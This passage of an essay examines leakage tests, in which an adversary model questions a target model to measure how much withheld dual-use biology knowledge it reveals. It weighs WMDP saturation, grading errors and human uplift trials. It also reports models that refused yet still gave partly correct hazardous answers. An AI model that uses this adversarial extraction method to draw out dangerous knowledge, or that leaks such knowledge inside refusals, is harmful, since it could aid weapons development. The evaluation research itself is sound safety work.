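A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish them. In early 2024, GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on the biology questions, 60 per cent on chemistry and 52 per cent on cybersecurity. Models have improved greatly since, so current frontier models probably have little room left to improve on at least the biology questions.

A target model that knows nearly every answer poses little problem for a leakage test, because the score depends on how much the adversary model learns. Two target models that both know every answer can still reveal different amounts. A low score is also easier to interpret when the target model knows the answers, since ignorance is unlikely to be the reason for it.

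Saturation in the adversary model matters much more, because a model that already has the answers cannot show a gain. Small models had more room for gains in 2024, but Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, already scored 66 per cent in biology, 44 in chemistry and 43 in cybersecurity.

As the adversary model gets stronger, the questions it still gets wrong become less representative. Suppose 3 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, and the adversary model is marked wrong on all of those questions because it answers them correctly. These errors would account for fewer than one in ten misses by a model that misses 35 per cent of the benchmark, but more than half of the misses by a model that misses 5 per cent. A leakage test with a strong adversary model could therefore measure mainly whether the target model repeats the errors in the key.

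Newer adversary models may also have seen the questions during training, because WMDP has been public since 2024. On MMLU, Balepur and colleagues found that ten models averaged 85 per cent on the questions that appeared online and 75 per cent on the rest. Some of this gap may exist because easier questions are more likely to end up on study websites. Still, an adversary model that has memorised the answers has a high p0, so it will show little leakage however much the target model reveals.

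An old, small adversary model avoids these problems, but its result says little about a capable user.

### Other tests of knowledge

The questions have to be harder or newer for a stronger adversary model. One candidate is the Virology Capabilities Test, published by Götting and colleagues in 2025, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as a challenging multiple-choice evaluation that combines text with images. A small adversary model that reads only text couldn't take the full test. Because the test is multiple-choice, an evaluator should first run it with the questions hidden, as O'Brien and colleagues did with WMDP.

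Li and colleagues suggest writing questions from scientific papers that appeared after a model's training data ends. For a leakage test, the papers would ideally have appeared after the adversary model's training data ends but early enough to be in the target model's. The adversary model's starting confidence would then reflect guessing and general background knowledge, and a large gain in confidence would be easier to attribute to the target model.

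O'Brien and colleagues also made a test that would be useful for checking the method. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, aiming for questions that non-experts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Models trained on filtered data did well when they could read the abstract, so a model without the knowledge can still use it when a text supplies it. An evaluator could measure how much each abstract raises the adversary model's confidence and treat that as the gain from a complete leak. If the abstract barely raises the adversary's confidence, a low score for the target model is not evidence that it leaks little.

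A model that is not shown the options cannot eliminate wrong ones or pick the longest. To test models this way, O'Brien and colleagues first used OpenAI's o3 to find 197 biology questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with the option "all of the above". On the remaining 1,076, they gave the model only the question and calculated the probability it assigned to the text of each of the four answers. They corrected for length, since longer text is almost always less probable, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. The models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance, although they had scored about 34 per cent on the stricter multiple-choice subset, so seeing the options together probably helped them. This version may also miss some knowledge, because a model that has learned a fact may still assign a low probability to the benchmark's wording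 of it.

Leakage scores calculated this way have the same wording problem. A transcript that uses the phrase in the answer key makes that phrase more probable, even if the adversary model hasn't identified it as the answer. An evaluator could convert the four length-corrected values into probabilities with softmax, but the ratio of those probabilities would depend on the correction, and the log gain would no longer measure an amount of information.

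Free answers require the adversary model to produce the information, not just recognise it. Sondej and Yang found that one of their training methods strongly prevented a model from producing the removed answers but left it able to recognise them among the options. They consider recognition much less harmful.

When the model answers in free text, the evaluator can use the share of correct answers instead of token confidence. The evaluator samples many answers before and after the exchange, and a grader marks each one against a reference. The grader's errors therefore affect the measured gain. Suppose the true share rises from 0.02 to 0.20, a log gain of 2.30 nats, and the grader accepts 90 per cent of the correct answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The measured shares are then 0.067 and 0.22, and the log gain falls to 1.19 nats. Most of this drop comes from false acceptances, which inflate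 the small starting share. The evaluator can estimate both error rates from answers that experts have marked, and correct the measured shares accordingly.

Many useful answers have several parts, and marking them only right or wrong hides partial leaks. In *Measuring the LEAK*, Staples, Cook and Hakak (2026) divide an attacker's goal into weighted components and score how fully a reply exposes each one. They designed this for judging a target model's replies to jailbreaks, but an evaluator could apply it to the adversary model's own answers before and after the exchange. If the components have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the exchange adds only the second, the score rises by 0.3. This rise measures a change in quality, not probability, so it has no equivalent in nats. The weights also depend on expert judgement. Experts would have to specify the components of a dangerous answer too, which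 means writing down the kind of material that Li and colleagues chose not to publish.

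## Whether a confidence gain predicts real uplift

A leakage score measures what an adversary model gains from a transcript. Decisions about releasing a model depend on uplift, which is how much better a person does a real task with the model than with the other resources available. An evaluator has to accept four premises to infer uplift from a leakage score.

1. What informs a small language model also informs a person.
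2. A gain in choosing among four options carries over to producing an answer unaided.
3. Separate facts add up to a workable plan.
4. A workable plan leads to success in practice.

The inference depends on every premise, so it is no stronger than the weakest one. Researchers can test the premises in *human uplift studies*. A paper led by the research institute RAND defines these as studies of how AI affects human performance relative to a status quo, typically with a randomised controlled trial (abstract reprinted in Signature Science, 2026). Such a trial randomly assigns which participants may use a model, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

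### Models and people as readers

A confidence gain can overstate what a person would learn, because even a small adversary model was trained on far more biology than a novice has read. A transcript that only mentions the right technical term may raise the model's confidence in the correct answer, because the term often appeared near that answer in its training data. A novice would first have to work out which of several unfamiliar words matters. The gain can also understate what a person would learn. The adversary models in the October 2024 experiment normally had six exchanges with the target model, while a person can keep asking for weeks, search the web and compare several models.

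*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models help people with computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using mid-2025 models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task in one of the two conditions. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. After statistical adjustment, access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

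Models therefore do inform people, at least about written questions, but it is hard to predict how much from the models' own results. The table gives the share of correct answers on four of the benchmarks. For models alone, it shows the average of several models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the best model's score on the other three.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
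|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 |

The best model scored more than twice as high on the molecular biology test as on Humanity's Last Exam, yet novices with models scored slightly lower on the molecular biology test. This may be partly an artifact, because a few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam online and the samples were small. But the novices also missed about half of what the best model could have given them in molecular biology, presumably because they asked the wrong questions or didn't trust the right answers. The reader used to compute a leakage score doesn't have these problems, or at least not to the same degree.

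People's confidence is no better a guide to accuracy than a model's. Participants who said they were 100 per cent sure were right about 45 per cent of the time with access to models and 35 per cent without. Access to models also raised confidence at every stage. A human version of the leakage test would have to check whether people's answers are correct, because some of the rise in confidence could come from the fluent tone of the models' replies.

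### Choosing an answer and producing one

A transcript that barely helps a real user can get the same leakage score as one that states the answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a novice who sees no options can think of 50 equally plausible answers to a question. The benchmark lists the correct answer and three of the wrong ones. A transcript that rules out exactly those three makes the adversary model certain, so its confidence rises from 0.25 to 1, a log gain of 1.39 nats. The novice's confidence rises only from 1/50 to 1/47, a gain of 0.06 nats. If a second transcript states the answer, the adversary model again gains 1.39 nats, but the novice gains log 50, or 3.91 nats.

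Which case is more common depends on the adversary model's questions. If the adversary has seen the answer options, it will naturally ask about them, and the transcript will show the target model ruling out options that a real user would never have thought to ask about. An evaluator could avoid this by hiding the options until the adversary has finished questioning the target model.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models also did better on a benchmark that requires short written answers. This is evidence that models help people produce answers, but for the premise to hold, the target models with the largest gains on multiple-choice questions must also have the largest gains on open questions.

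### From separate facts to a plan

Glukhov and colleagues measure leakage because pieces of permitted information can add up to something dangerous. But someone has to combine them, and the average confidence gain over separate questions poorly predicts whether they can.

A small confidence gain can have a large practical effect. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each step requires the right choice among four, and one mistake ruins the whole plan. A target model that raises a user's confidence in each right choice from 0.25 to 0.80 has an average log gain of 1.16 nats. If the choices are independent and the confidences are well calibrated, the chance of getting all 20 right is still only 1.2 per cent. If a better target model raises each confidence to 0.966 instead, the average gain grows by only 0.19 nats, about a sixth of the first gain, but the chance of a correct plan rises to 50 per cent.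 One mistake is less likely to ruin a real project, since people notice failures and try again.

Even models that have the facts often fail to use them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the LAB-Bench in the table above, gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which are based on what the laboratory actually decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed.

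This is a company's preprint with one run per task. The task builders reworked tasks that a model passed too easily, which lowers the scores by design, and a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only sensible one. The result on hints is the most useful part for judging leakage. Knowing the facts wasn't enough to make a good decision, so a confidence gain on facts may not predict uplift. But if a single sentence can turn known facts into a good decision, a very small leak containing that sentence could matter a great deal.

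The long tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study give mixed evidence. On one coding task, participants with models averaged 0.778 and those without averaged 0.167. On a long design task, the group with models did no better, averaging 0.534 against 0.582. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for the design task, which left less for a model to add, and the instructions mistakenly omitted a required section. Neither task alone supports a strong conclusion, so the premise remains plausible for some kinds of work but unproven in general.

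### From a plan to success in practice

The main evidence on laboratory work is a trial that ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that model a longer dual-use procedure, one with both legitimate and harmful applications. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no methods. The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Assessors didn't know who had used a model.

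Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, and the main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Bayesian estimate, core sequence | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
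| Bayesian estimate, typical task | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row doesn't show that the models were useless. Two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead, and the interval is compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to more than a doubling.

The trial was too small to detect an effect reliably when successes were so rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they calculate a 36 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise in completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The trial would probably have missed an effect of that size, which would matter for safety.

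Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that pools all five tasks. It estimates a 1.42-fold effect on a typical task, with an 85.5 per cent probability that language models help. The interval still includes a reduction by a quarter, but effects above 2.62-fold are unlikely, which counts against the most alarming claims about language models from mid-2025. However, the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the estimate is for a single task, not a whole project.

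Other results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and they completed the easiest core task about six days earlier. The difference in completing that task was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). It was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions (p = 0.025), though this was one of several comparisons.

### Tacit knowledge and wrong advice

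One explanation for the small effect is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. An article from the University of Cambridge calls the move to the physical world a "significant pinch point" and argues that designs always need testing there. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a wider pattern that fits this explanation, citing a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

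In contrast, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that models can supply some of this know-how by helping users troubleshoot and by substituting for knowledge that used to take decades of experience. The trial partly supports both views. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people learn manual skills better from demonstrations than from text. But more than half of the internet-only group completed the task that experts had expected to be hard because of its tacit skills, and models also seemed to help most with that task.

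*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reanalyses the trial and suggests that wrong advice was a large part of the problem. It examines participants' notebooks and conversations for another core task, which began with a choice of materials and method that participants could make entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct. Only 12 people succeeded, so a lack of practical skill looked like the obstacle.

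But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 of the 60 people used a combination and method that could have worked. The other 31 failed because of wrong choices, and 17 more failed despite a workable approach. Practical skill still mattered, but 41 per cent of the people with a workable approach succeeded, about twice the 21 per cent that the original count implied.

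This makes the trial by Hong and colleagues weaker evidence against knowledge tests than it first appeared. If novices failed because the models gave them wrong information, a model that gives correct information could help them more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. No comparable laboratory trial seems to have tested those models yet. The trial's estimate of 1.42 is from mid-2025, so it doesn't set a limit on what current models can do.

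### The case for the proxy

A leakage test takes hours or days of computing, and no participant learns anything dangerous from it. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. One of METR's researchers helped run the trial. Four leading models came out during that time. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so even a good trial will usually report on models that people have already been using for months.

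Evaluators can reuse a benchmark's questions on every new model, which saves money over repeated trials. Building a good benchmark can still cost as much as a trial: METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Evaluators can also use the same questions to compare two versions of a target model, with the same adversary model and controls, and notice a jump long before a trial could reveal it.

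Leakage tests could also provide reassurance about models that score well on knowledge tests. METR explains that, until recently, developers could help rule out danger by showing that a model did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Leading models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, but they could still get low leakage scores if they reveal little of their knowledge.

A refusal rate can't measure how much information a model leaks, because it counts a reply as safe even when the refusal contains useful information. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, found some refusals of this kind. On one computer-based task, the model partly or fully refused 23 per cent of the time, but even then it usually submitted a partly correct answer. On another, every run included a statement of refusal, but the model still met many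 of the criteria. A before-and-after score would register the information in these replies.

METR proposes running trials about twice a year to validate the cheaper tests that developers use in between. A leakage score is most convincing as one of those cheaper tests. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds worrying uplift, which isn't possible once anyone can download the model.

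### What developers rely on

Few developers had run uplift trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Such a trial tests whether a model helps people plan, but not whether the plan would work.

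More recent judgements combine several kinds of evidence. One Anthropic system card, the report published with a model, lists long written tasks, questions with images and an uplift trial among its biological tests. Anthropic also compares new models with earlier ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance capabilities beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but said this judgement was uncertain. Such comparisons save time, but their reliability depends on the evidence about the earlier model.

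SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 used knowledge tests, tasks for AI agents and about 22 hours of conversation between the model and three experts. The model scored higher than the experts on the knowledge tests. SecureBio still thought that the model's tendency to withhold practical detail probably limited the uplift to novices, and was more concerned about experienced users. SecureBio had access to the model for only eight days, so it could not run an eight-week trial.

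None of these tests measures how much a second model's confidence rises. The published judgements therefore seem to rely little, if at all, on leakage scores, although the experts who look for useful details in partial refusals check for much the same thing.

Critics argue that knowledge tests leave out most of what makes laboratory work hard. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes the related criticism that benchmarks built from figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. OpenAI responded with a new benchmark of 100 tasks based on raw experimental data.

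Defenders reply that the tests have value but need to be harder. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks no longer provide information about leading models. A harder group of tasks still separates the models, and recent gains are concentrated among difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks. That relevance remains a hypothesis until someone compares the scores with what people can do.

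Experts' intuition is not a good substitute for that comparison. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet-only group and 27 per cent of the group with models would complete the core sequence, and both predictions were too high. Uplift also differs from risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely if a future study found fivefold uplift.

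### A study that could test the inference

Zhang and colleagues measured both the models' own accuracy and the performance of people who used them, which comes close to a validation study. However, neither they nor Hong and colleagues calculated leakage scores. A direct test would measure both leakage and human uplift for the same target models.

The study could use a harmless practical subject, such as watch repair, so that nobody would have to handle hazardous material. Researchers would train several versions of one model to withhold information about the subject to different degrees. All versions would start with the same knowledge but leak different amounts of it.

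The cheapest part of the study would have people answer questions, read the same transcripts as the adversary model, and answer again. Half the participants would choose from four options, and half would write their own answers. With 100 questions, a correlation of about 0.20 between the adversary model's gains and people's gains would be statistically significant. A strong correlation for participants who chose from options and a weak one for those who wrote their own answers would show that the multiple-choice format is the problem.

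Other participants would then write a repair plan after consulting the models freely, while a control group would write one using only the internet. Experts who didn't know which group each plan came from would mark the plans before the participants carried them out. The researchers could then see whether leakage predicts better plans, and whether better plans lead to more repaired watches.

Comparing models this way would be expensive because each model needs its own group of people. Detecting a rise in success from 20 to 40 per cent takes about 80 people per group, so ten models and a control group would need about 880. With only ten models, the correlation between leakage and uplift would have to reach 0.63 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.9, but chance accounts for half of the variation in measured uplift and a fifth of the variation in leakage scores, this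 measurement error lowers the expected correlation to 0.57. Even if leakage were an excellent proxy for uplift, the result would then probably not be significant, so the study would need larger groups or more models.

The researchers should also publish their predictions before the trial starts, and record each target model's refusal rate and its own accuracy on the questions. If either of these simpler measures predicted uplift as well as the leakage score did, there would be little reason to run an adversary model. Even if the leakage score predicted uplift well in watch repair, that result would need to be confirmed in a supervised laboratory, with harmless tasks like those in the 2025 trial, before a developer relied on it for decisions about biology or chemistry.
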